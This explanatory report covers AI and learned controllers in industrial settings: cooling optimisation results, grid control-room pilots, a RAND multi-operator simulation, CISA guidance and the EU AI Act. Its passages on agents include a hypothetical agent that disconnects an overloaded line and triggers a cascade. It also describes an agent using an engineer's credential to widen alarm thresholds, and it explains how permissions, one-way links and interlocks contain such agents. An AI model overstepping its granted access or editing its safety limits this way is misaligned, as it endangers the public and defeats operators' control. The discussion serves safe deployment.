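Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained their controller on records of how an existing system had behaved instead of in a simulator. They argue that simulated server rooms differ too much from real ones. Meta's results show that a simulator can be good enough, at least for a company that knows its own buildings well. Records have a different weakness, because they don't show what happens at settings the old controller never tried.

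Zhan and colleagues tested their controller for 2,000 hours (about 83 days) in a large commercial data centre, where it set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units. It cut cooling energy by 14% to 21% and broke no safety limits. This is weaker evidence of safety than the four years at Yokkaichi because the test was much shorter.

Their scoring formula illustrates why a learned controller needs limits outside itself. During training, it lost points for fan power, which rises with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power by about 27%. It also lost points for heat. For each temperature sensor, the penalty was

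weight × ln(1 + e^(temperature − threshold))

Before the weight is applied, the penalty is about 0.01 at five degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 5.0 at five degrees above it. Overheating is therefore penalised but not forbidden. If the weight is too small, the controller may learn to run slightly too hot to save fan power. A temperature limit imposed from outside the controller prevents this.

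| Controller | What it sets | Reported saving | What the saving applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials | Two valves on a distillation column | 40% | Steam used to maintain the liquid level |
| Google, 2018 | Data-centre cooling equipment | About 30% | Energy per unit of cooling |
| DeepMind and Trane | 12 settings of a chiller plant | 9% and 13% | Energy used by the chiller plant |
| Meta | Airflow into the data centre | 20% | Energy used by supply fans |
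| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves of cooling units | 14–21% | Cooling energy |

These percentages cannot be ranked because each has a different denominator. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) also warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. Zhan and colleagues wrote that most data centres still used conventional controllers, which people tune by hand and run cautiously to avoid overheating. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the development of algorithms.

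### Time to harm and time to intervene

Cooling systems and distillation columns are relatively forgiving places to try a learned controller because they change slowly. A room full of air or a column full of liquid takes time to heat up, so one bad setting does little damage if something corrects it soon. The safety margin is

margin = time to harm − time to intervene

where the time to intervene includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, doing it and waiting for the equipment to respond.

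Suppose a server room is at 24°C, the servers are at risk above 32°C, and a controller slows the fans so much that the air warms by half a degree a minute. The air would reach 32°C after 16 minutes. An automatic check that runs every five minutes detects the problem within five. Switching to the fixed rules takes one minute, and the fans need four more to stop the rise. The warming therefore stops within ten minutes, at 29°C or below, which leaves a margin of at least six minutes.

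Now change one thing at a time:

| Invented case | Time to harm | Time to intervene | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Operator first phones a manager, which takes 8 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 minutes | −2 minutes |
| Denser servers warm the room four times as fast | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | −6 minutes |

The phone call in the second case is realistic, because operators at Yokkaichi called to ask whether they could stop the AI. Operators should have permission in advance to switch a controller off, even if they sometimes interrupt one that was working correctly. In the third case, the servers may overheat before even the automatic check runs, so the room needs a faster local control. Only automatic protection can act in time when harm takes a fraction of a second, as with some switching on an electricity grid.

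Some actions also take longer to reverse than others. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, so the controller could correct a poor choice at its next step. Chillers, however, could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. If the AI had wrongly turned one off on a hot afternoon, the building might have had to wait to get that cooling back. The researchers used fixed rules to set the number of running chillers, mainly to make learning easier, but this also meant that the learned part of the controller did not control the setting that was hardest to reverse.

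Mistakes in a slow process can also go unnoticed. Temperature sensors drift over months, and a controller relying on one that reads a degree too low will let the water get a degree too warm without triggering an alarm. Because both the harm and its detection take a long time, regularly comparing the sensor with a second one is more useful here than a fast shutdown.

### Language-model agents in plant control

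Newer research applies other kinds of agent to the same equipment. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for testing reinforcement learning and "agentic AI" on the liquid cooling of large computers. The team is from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US research centre. A good score is a reason to try an agent as an adviser, as JSR did with FKDPP after simulation, but it is not evidence that the agent would be safe on live equipment, where pumps wear out and sensors stick.

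A language model would be fast enough to control slow processes. The model in Bindschaedler's repair agents took about 13 seconds to reason, which is well within a five-minute control cycle.

How far the plant's limits and interlocks would restrict an agent depends on what the agent can write to. If it only returns numbers for the same two valves as FKDPP, those at Yokkaichi would restrict it in the same way. If it works through an engineer's account on the plant's control system, as Kiro reportedly worked through an engineer's role at AWS, it may also be able to raise an alarm threshold or widen an operating limit. To make sure those limits hold, an operator has to keep the agent from getting the credential for changing them, and leave the most important interlocks in separate hardware.

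## AI in electricity grid control rooms

The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and in data centres each adjust one slow process, so there are usually minutes to correct a bad setting. There is less time on an electricity grid, because power flowing between two places spreads over every line that connects them, and when one line fails, the load on the others changes almost immediately.

Grid operators keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz, and if demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Operators then call for more output or, in an emergency, cut off some customers. They also limit the flow on each line so that it doesn't overheat, and they switch lines and transformers in and out of service, for example so that crews can repair them.

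Much of the switching is already automatic. A protective relay measures the current on a line and, if the current passes a set level, can open a circuit breaker (a heavy-duty switch) in a fraction of a second. On local networks, self-healing switches isolate a damaged stretch of cable and supply the homes beyond it from another direction. All this equipment follows fixed rules, as Facebook's scripted server repairs did. An AI agent would instead choose a switching action that nobody had written down for that situation.

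### Pilots by level of authority

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is studying how AI could help grid operators during storms, surges in demand and attacks. PNNL (2026) announced in July that it would develop and evaluate AI systems with AWS in its Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center. Like a staging environment for software, the centre's two control rooms mirror real ones but run a simulated grid, so a bad decision there doesn't cut off anyone's power.

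The AWS tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of the physics of electricity. According to AZoM, a science news site that carried the announcement, researchers turned to this approach because language models make factual errors. The tools might help an operator decide where to shut off power during a wildfire. Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, said a person would use the information to make the decision. The laboratory has announced the work but no results. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) describe a similar division of work, in which an agentic "co-operator" sets out risks and options, a person decides and acts, and the existing automatic controls stay separate.

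On 22 July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. One award funds a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The trade magazine POWER reports that the project concerns distribution systems, the local networks that deliver power to customers, but does not describe what the agents could change. Nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an approach can work.

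Software from a project led by Siemens Energy would generate switching options to relieve congested power lines and rank them by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. Operators would review each recommendation before anyone acted on it. Phase I should produce a prototype, which the team will test against conventional calculations.

The SCI Institute at the University of Utah describes agents that would act on data centres instead of the grid. One agent estimates the cost of each computing job, another chooses among permitted actions, and a third models possible grid conditions. A wrong choice about one job would probably only delay it, but many data centres cutting their demand at once could unbalance the grid.

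AI has the least authority in planning studies. Before a large data centre connects, engineers calculate whether the grid can carry the extra load. Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said studies that take months or years could take minutes. His laboratory is developing GridSearch with AWS for these connection requests, according to its *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers*. The laboratory also leads a three-year, $14.2 million project on an AI model of the grid. An error in a planning study can be expensive, but engineers have time to find it before the new load draws any power.

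California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, has tested language-model agents on its own records, but only as advisers. In 2025 it began a pilot of Genie, a tool from the software company OATI, to check requests to take lines and power stations out of service. Under the plan Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Genie would look for anomalies in each request, identify the affected parts of the grid and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events.

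Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that staff tested four agents one at a time because AI systems can state false things as fact. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, suggests that Genie could eventually trigger real-time decisions to reroute power. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan do not describe such a plan, and write that operators will keep the final decision and that any further use of AI will need testing, review and executive approval. These accounts all predate the pilot's results.

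AI also has an advisory role in other work. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations. eGridGPT, an earlier project from the US laboratory NREL, helps operators by analysing procedures. NREL calls it the first research effort to apply generative AI in a grid control room.

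| Project or equipment | What it may do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| GridSearch, Brookhaven and AWS | Planning studies | In development |
| Genie, California ISO | Advise on maintenance requests | Pilot begun in 2025 |
| Siemens Energy's switching tool | Advise on switching | Phase I award |
| PNNL and AWS | Advise operators in a simulated control room | Announced July 2026 |
| University of Utah's agents | Act on data-centre workloads | Award |
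| EPRI's Scalable Agentic Grid Engine | Not specified | Award |
| Relays and self-healing switches | Switch live equipment under fixed rules | Routine use |

No language-model agent in the published descriptions has authority to switch live grid equipment on its own, and there appears to be no documented case of one doing so. RAND, a US research organisation, writes that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but it names no system and could mean fault-locating software or rule-based switches. Utilities don't disclose every system they run, so the absence of a documented case is only moderate evidence that none exists.

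### Switching to relieve an overloaded line

Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, carry 600 megawatts from a group of power stations to a city. Power divides between parallel lines in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so A carries 400 megawatts and B carries 200. Line A can carry 350 megawatts indefinitely, but 400 for only 15 minutes. A third line, C, is identical to B and has been off for maintenance.

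| Megawatts | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term limit | 350 | 320 | 320 |
| Present flow | 400 | 200 | off |
| After connecting C | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| After disconnecting A instead | off | 600 | off |

An AI agent proposes connecting line C. Software then runs a power-flow check, which calculates where the current would go after the change. All three lines would be within their limits. The check also covers a line failing afterwards. If line A failed, B and C would each carry 300 megawatts, which they can sustain. If B or C failed, line A would be back at 400 megawatts, and the operators would have another 15 minutes to act.

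The operator approves the change and the control system closes the breakers on line C. If the check takes one minute, approval three and switching one, the overload ends with ten minutes to spare. Human approval adds less delay here than in cloud repair because grid operators are on duty day and night, while a cloud engineer on call may be asleep.

Until the command is sent, the operator can reject the proposal, rerun the check or withdraw the approval without changing anything on the grid. Even after the switching, the operator can return the flows to their earlier values by opening the breakers on C, as long as nothing else has changed.

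Suppose the agent instead disconnects line A because it is overloaded, and no check stops it. All 600 megawatts move to line B, nearly twice its limit. B's relay disconnects it to prevent damage, perhaps within seconds. If longer routes to the city exist, the power shifts to those, and their relays may disconnect them too. In such a cascade, each relay protects its own line as designed, but every disconnection adds load to the remaining lines.

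Closing the breakers on line A again does not reverse a cascade, because power stations may have shut down by then. Some need hours and an outside supply of electricity to restart. Operators cannot restore the grid from a snapshot as they could a database. They have to rebuild the balance between generators and millions of appliances step by step, reconnecting customers in small groups so that demand does not exceed supply.

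The power-flow check is the main protection against the second proposal, so it should not depend on the agent. POWER reports that Brookhaven's models learn how a grid behaves from data on voltage, power and frequency, instead of solving each case from scratch. Because this is faster, it could help an agent screen thousands of options. But if the agent and the check both used the same learned model, they could make the same mistake, so the final check should be a conventional calculation.

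A conventional check can also be wrong if its description of the grid is out of date. If the records show that the crew on line C has finished when it has not, the connection will still pass the check, which only calculates currents. Crews protect themselves by earthing the line and locking its switches, which control room software cannot undo. Genie cannot operate a switch, but a bad recommendation from it on a maintenance request could still lead to a bad decision elsewhere, because California ISO uses the information in these requests for market operations and reliability studies. In a similar case, Amazon said its retail site had an outage after an engineer followed AI advice drawn from an outdated wiki.

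### RAND's simulation of many operators with AI

Limiting each agent's permissions may not be enough on a grid, where many companies make decisions that affect one another. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), simulates what happens as more of these companies adopt AI.

The players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which decide how much to take for their customers. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, and the researchers score the grid as a whole:

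score = benefit of power used − cost of generating it − penalty × mismatch between supply and demand

At each step, the simulation picks one player at random to revise its decision, unless a communications fault has cut that player off. The player usually, but not always, chooses the best option it can see. The chance of each option is proportional to e^(T × payoff), so a higher T makes the options with the highest payoffs more likely. If T × payoff is 3 higher for one option than for another, the player is about 20 times as likely to choose it.

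The main experiment modeled AI by letting players who had it choose from their whole range of options, while players without it could move only a little from their current decision. The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps.

With few AI adopters, the grid improved towards the best score and stayed there. With more adopters, it improved faster at first, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much lower score. The paper is inconsistent about where instability begins, describing six adopters of each type as stable in one sentence and unstable in another.

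The falls began with occasional bad choices. A player with the whole range available can make a very large change in output or demand, and the others may be unable to move far enough to compensate. The players without AI were a stabilising influence because they were limited to small steps, so their mistakes were small and the next player could correct them. Nothing in the model corresponds to confusion, although RAND's own summary for general readers suggests that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' moves.

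Tapia and colleagues also tested faster decisions, more reliable communications and a greater likelihood of choosing the best option, but none of these advantages produced the same falls. The result is therefore a reason to worry about large, unrestricted changes more than about AI in general. The researchers varied one advantage at a time, so the study doesn't show whether better judgement would make up for a wider choice.

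Restricting the AI players to small steps removed the instability, but the grid still scored worse than in runs with few AI players. On a scale where zero is about the best possible score, the restricted grid settled roughly 60 times as far below zero as the average run with few AI players, compared with about 300 times for the bad outcome. The researchers suggest that a wider but still limited range might do better. They also recommend human oversight, or keeping AI to positions where its mistakes would have little effect on the rest of the grid.

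The simulation has players with different choices but no AI model. It does not include overloaded lines, failed substations or cascades, so it could not have produced the blackout in the switching example. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier study they built on, and RAND had not put the paper through formal peer review. The simulation is useful mainly for identifying a risk that tests of a single agent would miss. Two neighbouring operators could each approve an AI recommendation that is sound by itself, but the two together could overload a line. Preventing that requires a shared check or an authority that coordinates both operators.

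### Why operators want AI

Grid operators are turning to AI mainly because they have too much to follow. A report by a working group on AI in grid operation at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, covers data overload and the growing mental load on operators. E&E News reports that researchers at EPRI and at RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, have warned that renewable energy, electric vehicles and customers' own generators will make grids too complex and fast-moving for people to manage unaided. At California ISO, Abdul-Rahman hopes AI will give operators a better view of the grid and free up time for other work, according to the trade publication Enlit.

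There is some evidence of savings outside the control room. In a RAND model of one very cold week in Europe, AI control of heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

Speed is a weaker argument for the current pilots, because an AI system that only advises a person cannot help with a change that is over before the person has read the advice. AZoM reports that data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, and Hay said people cannot work at that speed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which administers the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's large grids, is also concerned about fast changes. It has seen large customers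 cut or swing their demand within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026). Such fast changes call for automatic protection or limits on how fast data centres may change their demand. Advice is more useful for problems that develop over minutes or hours, such as a storm or the overload on line A.

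### What regulators have asked

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, by about mid-November. They must then file updates twice a year, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026). *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the order as an audit.

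The commission is worried about risks including false outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and systems that fail outside familiar conditions. It will compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for managing AI. Its chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some uses may benefit New Yorkers overall. The uses reported in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation, but none involves switching.

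The order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set. This covers systems ranging from demand forecasting tools to agents that control breakers. A broad definition is sensible for a first inventory, because a narrow one would let utilities leave systems out. But the inventory will be of little use for judging the danger of an outage unless utilities also report which systems can send commands to equipment and whether a person approves each command.

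Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel have petitioned the state's utility regulator for details of each AI system that utilities use, including the level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Tong said his office knows that utilities use AI but that the extent is not public. Arizona had already asked its utilities about AI in forecasting, buying power and planning. In August 2026 it was still the only state with a formal inquiry, and no state regulator had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026).

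NERC's security standards already apply to AI, because any system with access to the computers that run the large grids must meet requirements for access control, change management and vulnerability checks. According to an article on Mondaq, a company may struggle to comply if it updates an AI model often or lets it run with little oversight. A relay's settings stay the same until an engineer changes them, but a new version of a model may respond differently to the same overload, so engineers would have to test it again before using it. Dej Knuckey, a columnist for the trade publication RTO Insider, similarly objects that AI could bring unpredictable behaviour into systems designed to be predictable.

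NERC has so far joined an industry effort to work out how much authority an AI system should have. EPRI (2026) launched the effort, SAFERai.power, in August to develop levels of autonomy, guardrails and an open-source tool for assessing risk. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, said that understanding the uses of AI would help his organisation see the benefits and work with industry on the risks. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Con Edison and the grid operators PJM and MISO among the other founding members. They know how control rooms work, but several of them also sell AI or plan to use it. An assessment would be more credible if someone without a stake in the deployment checked the evidence, particularly before an agent was allowed to operate a breaker.

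## Official guidance and law on AI in industrial control

State regulators in the US have mostly been finding out which AI systems utilities use. Cyber security agencies have advised operators on what an AI system in a plant should be allowed to do, but the advice is voluntary. The European Union has a binding law, though its main duties for critical infrastructure do not start until December 2027.

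The advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December 2025. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and has four principles:

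- **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI systems fail and train their staff to check the output.
- **Consider whether AI suits the job.** An established tool may do it well enough. Operators should also protect their data and find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment.
- **Set up governance and testing.** Someone has to be responsible for each system, and tests should begin away from live equipment.
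- **Build in oversight and failsafes.** People should be able to monitor the AI, and the plant should keep working if it fails.

A disclaimer states that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty. A US grid operator, for example, still has to meet NERC's security standards. Contributors to the document included the oil company BP and several firms that sell security products, such as Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

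### From sensors to business systems

The agencies use the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into layers. The lowest layer connects directly to the physical process, and the highest contains ordinary office systems.

| Level | Example at a water pumping station | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensors, pump motors | None directly, but the data can train models |
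| 1: local controllers | The small computer that sets a pump's speed | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's control screen | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | A database of past readings, called a historian | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Maintenance planning, accounts | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

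Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The guidance does not forbid other arrangements.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. Where data has to cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through an audited holding area. Their main concern is that attackers could use the AI system as a route into the plant. One-way transfer also protects against the agent's own mistakes, because the agent can't send commands over a link that only carries data outwards. Its proposals have to reach the control network some other way, most simply through a person.

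### An agent that proposes pump settings

Suppose a town's waterworks uses a language-model agent to reduce the electricity bill for three pumps that fill a tank. Every minute, the data historian sends copies of the tank level, pressure, flow and power use to the business network, where the agent runs. The agent detects that demand drops after midnight and proposes slowing pump 2 from 1,450 to 1,300 revolutions a minute. An operator checks the proposal and enters the new speed at the control screen. The local controller rejects any speed outside a fixed range. If the agent fails, the pumps keep to the timetable they followed before.

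This design fits the guidance well. The agencies recommend putting an AI system's suggestions through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They want operators to ask for the reasoning behind an output and to check the output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of the pump. They also recommend logging the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from any person's or machine's.

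If the agent sets the speed itself, it must either connect to the control network or run inside it, and no person sees the change first. The agencies advise operators to limit this kind of active control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices and an AI system may respond too slowly for the process, but they do not rule it out. For AI that updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds and other sensors that bring in a person when something looks wrong. The ENEOS controller, which sets two valves without approval, would not contradict this advice, but would call for caution.

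The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because it may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property. Under this advice, the waterworks should not let its agent decide whether to stop a pump when the pressure gets dangerously high. A fixed interlock can stop the pump without interpreting anything.

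Human approval also has limits, because false alarms distract operators and can lead them into further mistakes. The agencies therefore ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A detector that sounds accurate can still give more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if a pump develops a fault on one day in 200, an agent that detects 95% of faults but also raises an alarm on 2% of healthy days will give about 5 correct warnings and 20 false ones over 1,000 days. An operator who learns that four alarms in five are wrong may well start to ignore them.

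CISA and its partners recommend failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to get before they make the switch, and to explain in the plant's safety and incident procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, as some operators at Yokkaichi may have done.

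### Permissions on old equipment

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) covers permissions in more detail. CISA published it on 29 April with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Zero trust means checking every request for access, even one from inside the network. The guide does not discuss AI, but much of it applies to an agent that can change settings.

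The guide recommends least privilege, down to separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. If the waterworks did let its agent make changes, it could allow the agent to read every value but write only the speed of pump 2. It could also make that permission temporary, since the guide recommends granting powerful access only when needed and for a limited time. Safety systems should be on a separate part of the network from control systems, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the other.

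Much industrial equipment cannot enforce such permissions. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA, and many controllers are decades old. Such a controller may obey any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it, so a narrow credential alone would not restrict an agent. The limit has to come from something in front of the controller, such as a firewall or a gateway that passes only certain commands. The guide also describes data diodes, hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction.

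Under the guide, a change to the plant's configuration should go through engineering, safety and operational reviews, then receive formal authorisation from management. Staff should back up the full system immediately before and after the change. Doing all this for every new pump speed would be impractical, but it makes sense for a change to the controller's program or its permitted range of speeds.

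Some devices have no backup function, and others can be backed up only while offline. For these, the waterworks may need a spare controller that is already set up, or at least records good enough to rebuild the settings.

### No call to test the fallback

The December guidance calls for a fallback but does not recommend that operators test it. It recommends testing the AI system for accuracy, delays and compatibility with other equipment, but the system can pass all these tests even if nobody can run the station without it. The April guide comes closer to recommending a test of the fallback, because it recommends regularly testing backup files on development systems and testing incident response plans at least once a year. But restoring a controller's program does not show that an operator can take over a running pump in time.

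The waterworks could test its fallback with a simple drill. On a quiet night, it could disconnect the agent without warning the shift and measure how long the staff take to notice and return to the old timetable. If that takes 25 minutes and a bad setting could empty the tank in 20, the fallback is too slow.

The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly address office and internet systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards required of industrial equipment. They consider it an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. An operator who wants to follow the advice therefore has few recognised tests to apply.

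### When the EU AI Act applies

Apart from the uses it bans outright, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this category. It can be part of a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a lift, or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Chemical production is not on the list, so a controller like the one at ENEOS would have to qualify as high-risk in some other way.

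The definition of a safety component is therefore crucial, and the EU changed it in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. According to the regulation's introductory text, a system meant only for optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not have a safety function.

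An agent that saves electricity at a waterworks has no safety function by this test. It could still qualify under the second part of the definition if a bad setting might, for example, leave a hospital without water. The scope of that second part is unclear, because Annex III covers only systems "intended to be used" as safety components. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which a system must meet. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

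Asking for approval does not take a system out of the category. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft treats the intended purpose as decisive, whether or not a person is involved. CISA and its partners focus instead on how much the AI can do without a person, so the two approaches can give different answers about the same agent:

| What the pump agent does | December 2025 guidance | EU AI Act |
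|---|---|---|
| Proposes speeds to save electricity | Fits the advice | Probably not high-risk, unless a failure would endanger people |
| Sets speeds itself to save electricity | Limit or avoid without a person in the loop | Same purpose, so the same test, though a failure is more likely to cause harm |
| Decides when to stop pumps to prevent dangerous pressure | Almost certainly should not, if it uses a language model | High-risk |

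Giving an agent direct control of the pumps could therefore go against the agencies' advice without triggering the EU's high-risk duties, if the agent's maker intended it only to save energy and a failure would endanger nobody.

### Oversight, logging and the delay to 2027

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it in a safe state. The system must automatically record events while it operates. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

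These duties are legally binding, unlike the agencies' advice, but they do not guarantee recovery, since reversing an agent's output does not undo physical damage. The Act also does not specifically require a timed exercise in which staff take over from the AI. A provider might include one in its general testing, but providers of AI for critical infrastructure usually assess their own compliance. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that may need assessment by an outside body.

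The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. AI in machinery will mostly come under separate machinery rules, which the Commission must extend by August 2028 to cover high-risk AI.

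Systems already in use may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a private water company installs a high-risk system in November 2027, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Other units of the same model can also stay on sale without meeting the duties as long as the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Industrial equipment often runs for decades, so the exemption for private operators could outlast several generations of AI models. An agent whose operator regularly replaces the underlying model is less likely to stay exempt than a fixed controller, because a replacement might count as a significant change.
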